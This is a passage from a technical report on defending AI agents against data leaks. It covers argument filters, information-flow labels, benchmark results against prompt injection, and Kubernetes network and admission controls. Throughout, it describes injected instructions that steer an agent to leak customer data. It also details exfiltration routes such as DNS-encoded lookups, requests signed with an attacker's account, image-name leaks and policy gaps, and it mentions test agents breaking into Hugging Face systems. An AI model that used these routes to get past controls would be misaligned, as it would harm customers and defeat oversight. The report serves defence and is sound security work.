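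Dong and colleagues tested the monitor by replaying calls built from 12 of the synthetic sessions. It blocked all 12 calls that copied the profile. In another replay, which mixed permitted and barred uses of the occupation, it blocked nine barred calls and let three permitted ones through. The code worked as designed on all 24 calls, but Dong and colleagues never ran the monitor alongside a live agent.

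The monitor's main weakness for the support company is that it recognises only exact values and registered derivations. It would stop a note that copied the clerk's remark word for word, but let through one saying that the customer has had a hard year with her health.

### What filtering the arguments costs

Strict filtering of private data can break legitimate tool calls, which often need data from the context, such as an address for a courier or a name for a clinic. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLeak*, call this a fundamental trade-off.

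Fu and Fu measured the trade-off. Their filter, ArguShield, treats the model's call as a draft and gives each value one of three outcomes:

- Keep: the value has a known source, the task needs it, and the recipient may have it.
- Ask: the value may help, but it came from a stored profile or an earlier step and nobody has approved its release. It stays inside the system until the user agrees.
- Hide: the task gives no reason to send the value, or the recipient should not have it.

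In the owner's case, the filter should keep the description of the fault and hide the remark. If the agent added her phone number from the record, the filter should request confirmation.

Fu and Fu tested four 2026 models on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. The table gives averages across the models on the 60 everyday tasks. Results were similar on the other 60 tasks, which had stricter limits on release.

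| Set-up | Barred or unapproved values released | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84% | 97% |
| Privacy instruction in the prompt | 4% | 75% |
| ArguShield | 9% | 97%, if the user approves every request |

Agents given the instruction in the prompt leaked slightly less than agents with the filter, but they withheld so much that they failed a quarter of the tasks. The filter let agents keep working by asking the user about roughly one value in five. If the user refused every request, task completion fell to 93%.

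Most of ArguShield's remaining errors were overcautious. It wrongly withheld a value in 43% of them, asked a needless question in 39% and leaked data in 18%. The leaks were generally minor. On the everyday tasks, it let through 55% of barred low-risk details, such as preferences and schedules, but only 2% of medical, financial and similarly serious values. Fu and Fu found that removing the check on the recipient increased leaks more than removing any other check.

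On 26 tool definitions from real MCP servers, the filter cut the release rate from 84% to 3%. These results may overstate the filter's effectiveness, because software simulated the approving user. The filter also uses the task's success criteria, which are included in a benchmark but not in a support ticket.

Rewriting a sensitive value in a tool call can keep it private while still letting the agent complete the task. Li and Xu give the example of a user who asks about the weather near an oncologist's office, where the agent sends the weather service the name and address of a cancer hospital. Their software changes the location to "New York, NY". On 307 live calls, it reduced their own measure of privacy cost by 81% to 92%, and every rewritten call remained valid. But its detectors found only 43% to 70% of private items, depending on the category, and there is no obvious minimal version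 of a case note for software to substitute.

The support company could reduce the problem by changing the update tool to accept only a fault code, an action code and a short message to the customer. The remark could then appear only in the message.

### Labels that follow the data

A filter inspects the finished call and must infer where each value came from. Information-flow control instead records this in labels that follow the data through the system, and checks them before the data leaves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives every item two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read the item, and the integrity label records whether an outsider could have written it.

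The confidentiality label would stop the owner's note as follows:

1. Label the record. The lookup tool server returns each field with its permitted readers. The support staff, the accounts team, the outside service and the firm's employees may all read the firm's name. Only the support staff and the accounts team may read the remark.
2. Combine labels. When a text draws on several items, only those who may read all of them may read the result. The permitted readers of a text that uses the name and the remark are therefore the support staff and the accounts team.
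3. Carry the label to the argument. The note in the proposed call now has this set of permitted readers, *S*.
4. Compare it with the recipients. Whatever the update tool writes reaches the set *R*, made up of the support staff, the outside service and the firm's employees. The rule permits the call only if *R* ⊆ *S*, meaning that every recipient is a permitted reader. The outside service is not in *S*, so the check fails.
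5. Block, strip or ask. The system can refuse the call, have the agent write the note again without the remark, or put the call to a person.

Paraphrasing the remark doesn't change the label, because the label depends on what went into the note, not on its wording. But a list of readers limits only who may see the remark, not what they may use it for. The accounts team may read it to arrange instalments, and the same label would let them use it to decide whom to call about an upgrade. To control purpose as well, a company has to add it to the label, as Dong and colleagues do.

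### Why labels spread

Step 3 is hard because nobody can reliably tell which part of a model's input shaped which sentence of its output. The safe rule is to give everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read. Once the support agent has read the owner's record, everything it writes for the rest of the session carries the remark's label, so the system blocks even a note containing only "memory limit raised".

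Researchers call this label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents, without a language model, to see how far rearranging the agents could reduce label creep. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. That share fell when they gave the sensitive tools to only a few agents and let agents pass results directly to each other instead of through a coordinator. Adding agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement eliminated label creep, so they conclude that systems also need declassification, the deliberate lowering of a label.

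Another option is to estimate which inputs shaped a call and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) reports that its method removed significantly more surplus labels than six of seven alternatives and kept the labels on almost all attack cases. The approach can miss attacks because a wrong estimate can remove a label that should have stopped a call.

### A planner that does not read and a reader that cannot act

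Splitting the agent into two models, as Willison proposed in 2023, limits the spread without guessing. The planner model chooses the tool calls but doesn't see restricted results. The agent program stores each result and its label in a named variable, and the planner refers to the result by that name. The reader model, which has no tools, reads the variables it receives and writes its answer into a new variable, which takes on their labels.

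For the owner's ticket, the planner requests the ticket, the record and the logs, and gets back three names. It asks the reader what caused the fault and gives it only the logs. The reader doesn't receive the record, so its answer doesn't carry the remark's label. If the planner had included the record, the system would have blocked this one note, but the planner's context would still not contain the remark and its later calls would be unaffected.

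The logs also mention other customers, so a free-form summary of them could not go into the note either. FIDES lets the planner instead require the reader to answer yes or no, or to choose from a fixed list such as "out of memory", "disk full" and "unknown". The label records the type of the answer, and a rule can release such answers because they carry very little information. This is a controlled form of declassification, but a misled planner could still abuse it by asking many small questions about one customer.

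CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies the same separation more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planner writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs. An interpreter executes the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy function checks these labels against the tool's rules. An instruction hidden in a ticket can corrupt a value but can't add a step to the plan.

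FIDES plans one step at a time. It hides a result in a variable only when the result's label would restrict the planner's context, and the planner can still open the variable if its context takes on that restriction. This suits tasks in which the next step depends on what a document contains, such as a ticket that lists three requests. CaMeL's program can branch on a result, but the planner has to foresee the branches, which becomes difficult for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for such work average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for ordinary tool tasks.

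### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Most measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings and a set of injection attacks. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on it with GPT-4o. Without label rules, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against one using FIDES, so the separation in FIDES was not enough on its own. With the rules enforced, no attack succeeded against either agent.

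The next table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, label rules | FIDES, label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In three of the settings, label spread left the ordinary agent able to complete far fewer tasks, and FIDES recovered part of the loss. Travel was the exception because its rules let many tools run on untrusted data, so the rules did not reduce the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed, while GPT-4o struggled to work with variables. With OpenAI's stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so a better planner reduces the loss, though some banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent.

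In their experiment, Costa and colleagues hid data from the planner because it was untrusted, not because it was confidential. Their figures therefore don't show how much less an agent could do if it had to keep customer records out of its planner's context.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reruns CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, which lets a few attacks through. CaMeL would probably have done better in its own set-up, because the comparison ran it through an adapter. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss in task completion of up to 30% for CaMeL and FIDES. Dividing the work among several agents increases the loss, although *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) finds that most of it comes from protecting the individual agents.

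Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES. It gives the planner the labels on its data and the rules for each tool, so the planner can look for a way to do the task that complies. Prudentia can also prompt a person to vouch for a document once. If an email lists ten jobs, the person then gives one approval instead of approving each job.

With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action. On WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, text written by outsiders diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. It never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals on that benchmark.

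These gains concern untrusted data. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting a person permanently approve the release of a private document, but decided against it because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. If a note drew on the owner's remark, a person would still have to judge that tool call.

Other successors try to keep a refusal from ending the task. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that gives the agent a way to finish the task within the rules after a refusal. No attack succeeded against it in its tests. When the researchers removed the recovery plans, there were still no successful attacks on one benchmark, but task completion fell to 35%. CaMeLoT checks CaMeL's plan before any tool runs. For example, if a plan would change a deployment without first seeking approval, the checker returns the path that breaks the rule and the planner repairs it. Nikolaou and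 colleagues accept that the check will reject some safe plans because it has to approximate how loops behave.

APPA's tests leave out AgentDojo, partly because the newest models resist its standard attacks without any defence. Zero successful attacks on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence about a system built on a late 2026 model. Researchers' proofs about labels are the stronger reason to use them.

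### What the proofs cover

Costa and colleagues prove that their label rules enforce explicit secrecy. Roughly, this means that for a given series of steps, the data the agent writes where outsiders can see it does not depend on secret values. The proof doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from the choice of steps, timing or message sizes. For example, if the support agent opens a hardship case only for customers who have been ill, anyone who can see that a case exists learns about the illness. Noninterference, a stronger property, requires that secret data change nothing an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would effectively ban almost every outgoing call after the agent reads something secret.

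Proofs of the stronger property exist for narrower cases. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof for a CaMeL-style plan that holds even if an attacker completely controls the reader model. The proof covers one plan at a time, and in that plan the rules stop every outgoing message. The guarantee fails if the attacker can see refused requests with their arguments, but revealing only the name of the refused tool is harmless. The support company should therefore keep refused notes out of any log that the outside service or the customer can read.

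*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) applies a noninterference theorem to a CaMeL-style email agent to show that untrusted text doesn't affect a message's subject or body. The guarantee doesn't cover the recipient's address, which the agent took from an untrusted email, so a company that relies on the theorem needs a separate rule for addresses.

The proofs for FIDES and similar systems assume that the user, the planner and the tools are honest. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) shows how a dishonest tool can defeat labels on individual calls. For example, a tool that reads text from scanned documents keeps a salary sheet from one call, then adds it to a later request that sends an invoice to an approved outside service. The destination is allowed and the reply carries the invoice's label, but the service has received a document it was not entitled to see. Starting a fresh process for every call prevents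 this, unless one call legitimately handles both documents.

Costa and colleagues also assume that attackers can't observe requests to the model, so the proof offers no protection from the model's provider.

All of these guarantees depend on people labelling the data correctly. The clerk typed the owner's illness into the payment status field. If the company had labelled that field as readable by the outside service, so that support notes could mention overdue invoices, the check would work as designed and the remark would still go out with the note.

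## Network policy and the places data can be sent

Labels and argument filters act only on calls that pass through them. If an attacker gets code running in the agent's pod, that code can open a network connection without a tool call and send a customer's record to a stranger's server. Network policy limits the addresses a pod can connect to, whichever program opens the connection. It doesn't inspect the data being sent, so it would not have stopped the note about the owner's illness.

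### What a NetworkPolicy matches

A NetworkPolicy is a cluster object that lists the connections certain pods may accept (ingress) or open (egress). It selects the pods by label, a tag that administrators attach to cluster objects and that is unrelated to the confidentiality labels in FIDES. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a rule can identify the other end of a connection by pod label, namespace label or IP address range, and can limit the port.

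A pod may connect to anything until an egress policy selects it. After that, it may open only the connections that some policy allows. As in RBAC, rules can only add permissions. If one policy allows the gateway and an old test policy allows every address, the agent can reach every address. Both the sender's egress rules and the receiver's ingress rules must allow a connection between two pods.

Administrators usually start with default-deny, a policy that selects every pod in a namespace and allows no traffic. The support company would then allow its agent to connect to the gateway, the model endpoint and the cluster's name service. The agent needs the name service because default-deny also blocks the lookups that turn host names into addresses. In the tool servers' namespace, an ingress policy would allow connections only from the gateway.

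The cluster's network plug-in enforces these rules. If the plug-in doesn't support network policy, the API server still stores the policies, but they have no effect. The list of policies looks the same either way, so the company should test its rules by trying a forbidden connection from the agent's pod.

Small mistakes in a policy can also leave gaps. If an administrator writes an empty policy and leaves out the `policyTypes` field, Kubernetes denies incoming connections but leaves outgoing ones open. An entry with a namespace selector and a pod selector matches only pods that meet both conditions, but an extra hyphen before the pod selector splits it into two entries. The agent could then connect to every pod in the gateway's namespace, and to any pod in its own namespace that has the gateway's label.

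A pod may also run unprotected for a short time if it starts before the plug-in has processed a new policy. Whether existing connections survive a policy change depends on the plug-in. Podala Narasimha describes an emergency procedure for stopping a hijacked agent by applying a quarantine policy, revoking the agent's identity and scaling the agent to zero. Scaling to zero is necessary because the quarantine policy alone might leave an open connection running.

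### What a NetworkPolicy cannot express

NetworkPolicy has no field for a host name. The model endpoint and the outside customer-management service have fixed names, but their IP addresses can change at any time. The company would therefore have to keep updating the addresses in its policy or allow a wide range of addresses, including some that the cloud provider rents to other customers.

The rules also can't match a path in a web address, a tool's name or a word in a message. They can't require encryption, force traffic through a common gateway or log the connections they block. A pod can always reach the machine it runs on. A default-deny policy is only certain to block TCP, UDP and SCTP traffic. Some network plug-ins let through other protocols, such as ICMP, which `ping` uses and a program can use to carry data.

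Most network plug-ins don't apply network policies to pods that use the `hostNetwork` setting, which gives a pod its machine's own network connection. An agent that could deploy such a pod would escape the policy, so admission control has to refuse that setting.

### Rules on host names

Several network plug-ins add rules that use host names. AWS's *Use Network Policies with EKS Auto Mode* describes how this works on EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, when Amazon also manages the machines (Auto Mode):

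1. An administrator lists the host names a pod may contact.
2. The pod asks for the address of a name. A proxy checks the name against the list, and drops the request if the name isn't there.
3. If the name is on the list, the cluster's name service finds its current addresses.
4. The machine records those addresses for as long as the answer remains valid.
5. Filters on the pod's network interface let traffic through only to the recorded addresses.

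When a network policy allows a site by name, the network plug-in still filters traffic by IP address. Cilium, a widely used open-source plug-in, looks up the addresses for each name, and Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* says that its name rules share all the limitations of address rules. Many unrelated websites use the same content delivery network and share addresses, so if the company allows one of them, code in the pod may be able to reach another at the same address.

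A broader domain pattern also gives an agent more places to send data. In an example from Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies*, a rule that allows only one exact GitHub name blocks `support.github.com`, while the pattern `*.github.com` allows every subdomain. AWS advises against patterns like `*.amazonaws.com`, which cover a wide range of services. Anyone can rent storage under that name, so the pattern would let an agent copy customer records into an attacker's storage.

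### A Cilium policy line by line

Podala Narasimha gives an example Cilium policy for an agent that uses models hosted on Amazon Bedrock. The table lists the policy's parts in order.

| Part of the policy | Effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `endpointSelector`, with a label for agents | Applies the rules to pods with that label in the namespace `agents` | Pods without the label, which need a separate default-deny policy |
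| Port 53 of the cluster's name service, with the name pattern `*` | Lets the agent look up any host name | Data hidden in the names themselves |
| Port 8080 in the gateway's namespace | Lets the agent reach the gateway | Calls the gateway permits, and any other program on that port in that namespace |
| `toFQDNs`, with the host `bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com`, port 443 | Lets the agent send its context to the model | Text in the context, and requests made under somebody else's account |

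The policy's main benefit is that it stops a misled agent from sending data directly to an unlisted host. Suppose an attacker exploits a bug in the support agent's program and runs a script that posts customer records to a rented server. The script can look up the server's address, but the plug-in drops the connection because no rule allows it. The plug-in runs outside the pod, so it blocks the connection even if the attacker controls everything inside.

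The open lookup rule lets data get around this protection. The cluster's name service may forward a query to the server responsible for the domain being looked up. If an attacker owns `attacker.example`, code in the pod can look up a name that starts with encoded customer data and ends in that domain, and the attacker's server receives the data in the query. A host name can hold about 250 characters, enough for roughly 125 bytes of encoded data. A customer record of 2,000 bytes would take 16 lookups. All 10,000 records would take 160,000 lookups, or about 27 minutes at 100 a second.

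A misled model can't leak data through DNS lookups by itself, because the agent program looks up only the hosts it needs. The attacker must run code in the pod or find a tool that looks up names the model chooses. The support agent has no tool for running code, so its risk is lower than that of a coding agent, which runs code routinely.

The company can close this route by replacing `*` with the names of the gateway and the model endpoint. AWS's version already filters lookups against the allowlist. Podala Narasimha's version for GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service, permits the lookups with an ordinary NetworkPolicy, which can't restrict the names a pod looks up.

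Narrow lookup rules sometimes break programs. Microsoft warns that containers based on Alpine, a small Linux distribution, may fail to find hosts under Cilium's rules, and suggests adding patterns such as `*.example.com.*.*`. But that pattern also matches `record.example.com.attacker.net`, which lets data leak out again, up to 63 characters at a time. Writing out the cluster's own domain suffixes in full is safer.

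The model endpoint rule has a less obvious gap because every Bedrock customer in the region uses the same hostname, `bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com`. Code in the pod could sign a request with credentials for the attacker's own AWS account, put customer records in the prompt, and have that account log the text. The network plug-in can't distinguish this request from the agent's normal traffic. This risk is separate from the company sending data to its own provider by design.

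The allowlist may also omit hosts that pods need. Podala Narasimha recommends two ways for EKS pods to obtain Amazon credentials, and one requires a call to Amazon's token service, which the policy doesn't allow. Administrators tend to add hosts when they run into such failures, and each added host is another place data can go.

### EKS, AKS and GKE compared

AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies* (2025) announced host-name rules for EKS. Ten months later, in October 2026, Podala Narasimha wrote that such rules are native on GKE and on AKS, Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service, but not on EKS, which is too broad. For EKS, he advised installing Cilium or forcing traffic through a proxy.

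His advice is still right for EKS clusters that don't use Auto Mode, because AWS's rules work only on Auto Mode machines. In a cluster that mixes machine types, the company has to make sure that the agent's pod runs on an Auto Mode machine. Cilium isn't a remedy everywhere on EKS either, because AWS doesn't support Cilium's own policy format on machines in a customer's data centre, according to its *Configure Kubernetes Network Policies for hybrid nodes*.

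On EKS, host-name rules use an object called ApplicationNetworkPolicy. If one of these has the same name as an ordinary NetworkPolicy in the same namespace, the cluster accepts both without an error but may enforce neither correctly. EKS also offers cluster-wide rules that can deny a connection outright, which ordinary network policy cannot do. No policy in a namespace can override such a denial, so a forgotten rule from an old test could not reopen the route.

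Microsoft's documentation agrees with the paper that, on AKS, host-name filtering is part of a paid add-on and pods may slow down above 1,000 requests per second. The support agent would stay far below that rate, since 200 tickets a day with six model requests each comes to 1,200 requests a day. For GKE, Podala Narasimha reports that host-name rules require Google's newer network layer, Dataplane V2, and that each host name can have at most 50 addresses. A single model endpoint is unlikely to need more, but a large shared service might.

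### Reach through the tool servers

The Cilium policy covers only the agent's pod. The tool servers run in other pods with other network rules, so the agent can use any server it may call to send data to places it can't reach itself, as far as the tool's arguments let it pass data along.

| Program | Connections it needs | How a misled agent could send data out through it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's pod | Gateway, name service, model endpoint | Lookups, or another account at the model provider, if the attacker runs code |
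| Ticket reader | Ticketing system | None, if the tool only reads |
| Customer lookup | Database | None |
| Log reader | API server | None |
| Note updater | Outside customer-management service | The text of the note |
| Deployment tool | API server | Settings that make the export service send data |

The deployment tool server connects only to the API server, but the change it makes takes effect in the export service's pods. If the tool accepts a complete deployment definition, a misled agent could write a customer record into the export service's start-up command and have the command post it to an outside address. Whether that worked would depend on the export service's own network policy, which the company might not have written because the export service isn't an agent.

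An agent that can write a complete deployment definition has another way to send data out. Pod network policies don't cover it because the connection comes from the machine that downloads the deployment's container image, not from a pod. A misled agent could name an image on an attacker's server and include a customer's phone number in the image name. The attacker would receive the number in the download request even if the image did not exist. Admission control can refuse images from unapproved registries.

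A tool therefore works only if tool permissions and network policy both allow it. The gateway decides whether the agent may call the note updater, and network policy decides where the note updater can connect. GitLab's *Duo Workflow Flows should gracefully skip repo-level MCP configuration in sandbox mode* describes a conflict between the two. GitLab, a service for storing and testing code, runs agents in jobs that it calls flows. Developers had configured outside tool servers, such as one for the issue tracker Jira, but the sandbox allowed connections only to GitLab's own hosts. The flows kept trying to connect and filled their logs with errors. Here the network rule was stricter than the tool configuration, which is safer than the reverse.

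The tool servers need default-deny too. Podala Narasimha describes an attack in which an outside developer's tool server changes a tool's description so that the agent reads a secret and passes it to the server as an argument. He relies on default-deny to stop the server from sending the secret to an arbitrary host, but his network rules set default-deny only for the namespaces that hold agents and their code sandboxes. The support company would have to add it for the tool servers.

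### Connections that start outside the cluster

Network policy applies only to connections to or from a pod. Many model providers offer tools that run on the provider's machines, such as web search, a code sandbox or a connector to remote tool servers. The agent program turns these on in its request to the model endpoint. If the support agent had web search, an instruction planted in a ticket could make the model search for a phrase containing another customer's name and debts. The provider's machine would run the search, and the cluster's logs would contain only one more connection to the model endpoint. The search would not go through the company's gateway either, so the gateway would not check it.

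The company should turn off such tools in its account settings with the provider, or put a proxy in front of the model endpoint to reject requests that enable them. Leaving them out of the agent program's configuration is weaker, because an attacker who controls the program can turn them back on.

An employee's browser is also outside the cluster. If the agent's final message contains an image whose web address includes customer data, the data leaks when the browser loads the image. The company therefore has to stop its chat software from loading such images.

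Some vendors run tool servers on their own machines. Network policy can allow or block the connection to the vendor, but has no effect on where the vendor sends the data next.

### What an allowed service can do with the data

InfoQ (2026) points out that once a sandbox permits access to package registries, code hosts or internal services, an attacker can use them too. This is also true for ordinary software, but an agent can reason about the services it can reach and may find a path through an approved one that nobody intended. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

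Services with many customers are a common problem because a rule that allows a storage service allows every customer's storage there, including the attacker's. GitLab offers administrators a list of more than 100 recommended hosts for developers' tools, which is off by default. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* warns that someone could use these hosts to take data out. The list includes `*.s3.amazonaws.com`, where any Amazon customer can create storage, and `gist.github.com`, where anyone can publish text. Even without this list, an agent on GitLab's shared public site can reach other customers' public projects, as GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* notes.

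Other services pass on the data they receive. A customer-management service might email every new note to the customer, preview any link in it, or send updates to other software the customer has connected. An instruction planted in a ticket could make the agent write a note with a link that contains private data, and the service would send that data out when it opened the link to create the preview. The support company's network policy allows the connection to the service but doesn't control the next connection, which the service makes from its own machines.

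Nearly all traffic to outside services uses TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses, so the network plug-in can read the destination address and port but not the data being sent.

### Proxies, private endpoints and their costs

An inspecting proxy can check parts of a request that a network plug-in can't. The company allows the pod to reach only the proxy and sends all outside traffic through it. Like Cloudflare's handler, the proxy decrypts each request and checks the host, path, account and body against its rules before passing it on. A rule could allow the agent to update existing cases in the customer-management service but block requests to create a new connected app.

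The proxy needs careful protection because it handles every customer record and credential in readable form. Some programs accept only the real service's certificate and stop working behind a proxy. Others use connection types the proxy can't handle. In June 2026, some of GitLab's agents could not start because the sandbox's proxy did not support WebSockets, which are long-lived two-way connections. According to GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026), the fault followed a change to the default configuration and affected new projects that used the default setup.

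A simpler proxy leaves the traffic encrypted and reads only the host name at the start of the connection. It is cheaper to run and never handles readable customer data. But the client supplies that name, and the encrypted request may ask for a different site on the same content delivery network. A proxy that decrypts traffic and searches it for data such as phone numbers will still miss them if code in the pod encrypts the record before sending it.

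Account restrictions limit which accounts can be used on a shared service. On AWS, a private connection to the model endpoint can carry a policy that accepts only requests from the company's own account, so a request signed with the attacker's credentials fails. The company must also close the public route, or the attacker can use that instead. Podala Narasimha reports that Google's VPC Service Controls can limit where data goes even when a request has valid credentials. For services without such features, an inspecting proxy can replace every credential with the company's own. The proxy must also check web addresses, because some upload links contain the credential in the address.

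| Remedy | What it stops | Cost | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted lookups | Data hidden in host names | Upkeep, and failed lookups in some containers | Data sent to allowed hosts |
| Private endpoint with an account rule | Use of the provider through the attacker's account | Fees and set-up in each region; not every service offers one | Data the company's own account sends |
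| Proxy that reads host names | Direct connections to unlisted names | A proxy to run | Other sites on the same delivery network; misuse of allowed services |
| Proxy that decrypts | Unapproved accounts, paths and recognisable data | Readable copies of everything, certificate problems, delay | Encrypted or reworded data |
| No outside access from the pod | All direct connections out | Ordinary work that needs the internet | Data sent through tool servers |

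Podala Narasimha gives code sandboxes no outside access by default. When a task needs the internet, he sends the traffic through an inspecting proxy and requires a person's approval. This suits an agent that rarely needs the internet, but it would keep interrupting a coding agent that downloads packages every few minutes. For the support agent, the private endpoint probably brings the most benefit for the effort, because the agent needs the model endpoint for every ticket and the company has to set up the connection only once.

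### When the sandbox doesn't start

An allowlist has no effect if the software that applies it isn't running. GitLab runs each flow in a sandbox that checks network requests against a list of allowed hosts. The sandbox needs Anthropic Sandbox Runtime in the job's container image and permission to isolate the process from the rest of the machine. If either is missing, GitLab's documented default is to run the flow without the sandbox and write a warning in the job log. The job can then reach any destination its machine can reach.

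GitLab chose this behaviour so that flows would keep working. But an agent without its sandbox completes its tasks normally, so nobody has a reason to read the log. GitLab says a flow can run fine and still be unprotected.

GitLab 19.6 added the setting "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes a job fail if its sandbox fails to start. Owners of a top-level group, or administrators of a company's own GitLab installation, can turn it on for every project in the group or installation, and individual projects can't turn it off.

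GitLab documents a weakness in this setting. The setting checks for a command called `srt`, but a project that uses its own container image or set-up script controls what that command does. A developer could replace the command, by accident or on purpose, and the check would still pass. GitLab also says that set-up scripts run before the sandbox starts, with access tokens belonging to the person who triggered the flow. Anyone who can change a project's configuration file can therefore run commands outside the sandbox with a colleague's tokens.

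GitLab recommends a second barrier outside the job, such as a firewall on the machine or a Kubernetes NetworkPolicy on the job's pod. A NetworkPolicy still applies when the sandbox is missing or a project has replaced the `srt` command, because the cluster's network plug-in enforces it from outside the container. It can't match host names, so it has to allow more destinations than the sandbox's list does, but it can block a job from reaching the company's database and the cluster's internal services.

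## Admission control and what an agent can deploy

GitLab's flows could run without a sandbox because nothing outside the job required one. A Kubernetes cluster can require one through admission control. Admission control can also limit an agent's changes elsewhere in the cluster, such as the support agent's edits to the export service.

### One change, step by step

Suppose the deployment tool server asks the API server to raise the export service's memory limit from 512 MB to 1 GB. The documentation from Kubernetes sets out the order of the checks:

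1. Authentication. The API server identifies the tool server's account, `system:serviceaccount:tools:deployer`.
2. Authorisation. RBAC decides whether this account may update deployments in the namespace `exports`.
3. Mutating checks. These can alter the object. One built-in check, for example, can add a default CPU request to pods that have none. A company can add its own checks as webhooks, which are separate services that the API server calls.
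4. Validating checks. These receive the object as the mutating checks left it, and can only accept or refuse it. Rules stored as ValidatingAdmissionPolicy objects run first, inside the API server, and validating webhooks run after them.
5. Storage. If every check accepts the change, the API server stores it. A single refusal in either admission phase ends the request with an error.

Storing the new limit doesn't restart the service. A controller, a program that keeps the cluster in line with its stored objects, detects the change and requests new pods from the API server. Each request goes through the same five steps under the controller's account.

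The tool server can also send the change as a dry run, which goes through all the checks but stores nothing. If the gateway builds its preview this way, an engineer won't spend time approving a change that admission control would refuse.

According to the Kubernetes documentation, admission control cannot block reads (`get`, `list` and `watch`), so no admission rule runs when the log tool fetches a line containing a password. It can, however, refuse a connection into a running pod made through the API server.

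Admission control can still reduce how much sensitive data is exposed. Anyone who can list pods can read their environment variables, so the company could refuse deployments that put a password directly in one. The rule would have to recognise passwords by the variable's name or the value's format, and would miss some.

### Rules for running the agent

Admission control can, first, constrain how the agent itself runs. An ordinary container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other container on its machine. If an agent runs code that a model has just written, a kernel bug could let that code escape the container.

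Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* therefore rejects any Sandbox object that doesn't use gVisor, a runtime that puts a second kernel between the container and the machine. It also rejects a Sandbox that does any of the following:

- mounts a service account token, which would let code inside call the API server
- uses the machine's own network, which could expose the cloud provider's metadata server, an address that can hand out the machine's cloud credentials
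- runs as root, runs privileged containers or mounts the machine's files
- sets no limits on CPU and memory

The policy applies these rules to every container in the Sandbox, including the set-up containers that run before the main one. Otherwise an attacker could pair a harmless main container with a privileged set-up container. The project's test suite submits one compliant Sandbox and 17 others that each break a rule to a real API server, which accepts the first and refuses the rest. The tests show that the rules work as written, but not whether code can escape from a Sandbox that meets them.

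The policy checks only Sandbox objects, so none of these rules apply if a team deploys its agent as an ordinary deployment. Podala Narasimha covers part of this gap by enforcing Kubernetes' built-in "restricted" Pod Security Standard in every namespace that holds agents. The standard bars privileged pods and access to the machine's network and files, but it doesn't require gVisor. The company would need another rule to enforce that on all pods in the agents' namespace. It could also use a mutating check to add the gVisor setting when a pod has none. The Kubernetes project considers filling in an empty field safer than overwriting one already set.

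The published policy also assumes Google's GKE, because it requires two scheduling settings specific to that service. It would reject Podala Narasimha's own example of a hardened sandbox, which uses gVisor and has no token but lacks those settings. A company on Microsoft's AKS would have to rewrite the runtime rule, because the managed option there is Kata Containers, which gives each pod a small virtual machine. Podala Narasimha reports that Amazon's EKS has no managed equivalent, so customers have to install and patch a runtime themselves.

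A refusal can be hard to find when a person files a claim and the project's controller creates the Sandbox. The error appears in the controller's log, and the person sees only a claim that never produces a sandbox. If the person creates the Sandbox directly, they get the error immediately.

These rules are worth more to a coding agent than to the support agent, which runs no generated code.

### Rules for what the agent changes

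The second use is to constrain the changes an agent makes to other workloads. RBAC can allow the deployment tool to scale a service, but can't limit the number of copies. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can allow two copies and forbid zero, because its CEL rules can check the object's contents. According to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, the policy has no effect without a second object, a binding, which sets where the policy applies and what happens when a request breaks a rule. The API server can refuse the request, return a warning or record the violation in the audit log.

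Podala Narasimha's example covers requests to create, update or delete deployments and StatefulSets, a similar kind of object for services that keep data. It has three rules:

- The request may not touch a namespace whose name starts with `kube-`, or the namespace `agents`.
- The request may not delete a workload. The error message suggests a pull request instead.
- The request may not set the number of copies to zero.

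The first rule leaves out the namespaces of the tool servers and the gateway. An agent that could change the gateway's deployment could remove the checks on its own tool calls, so the support company should add both namespaces to the rule.

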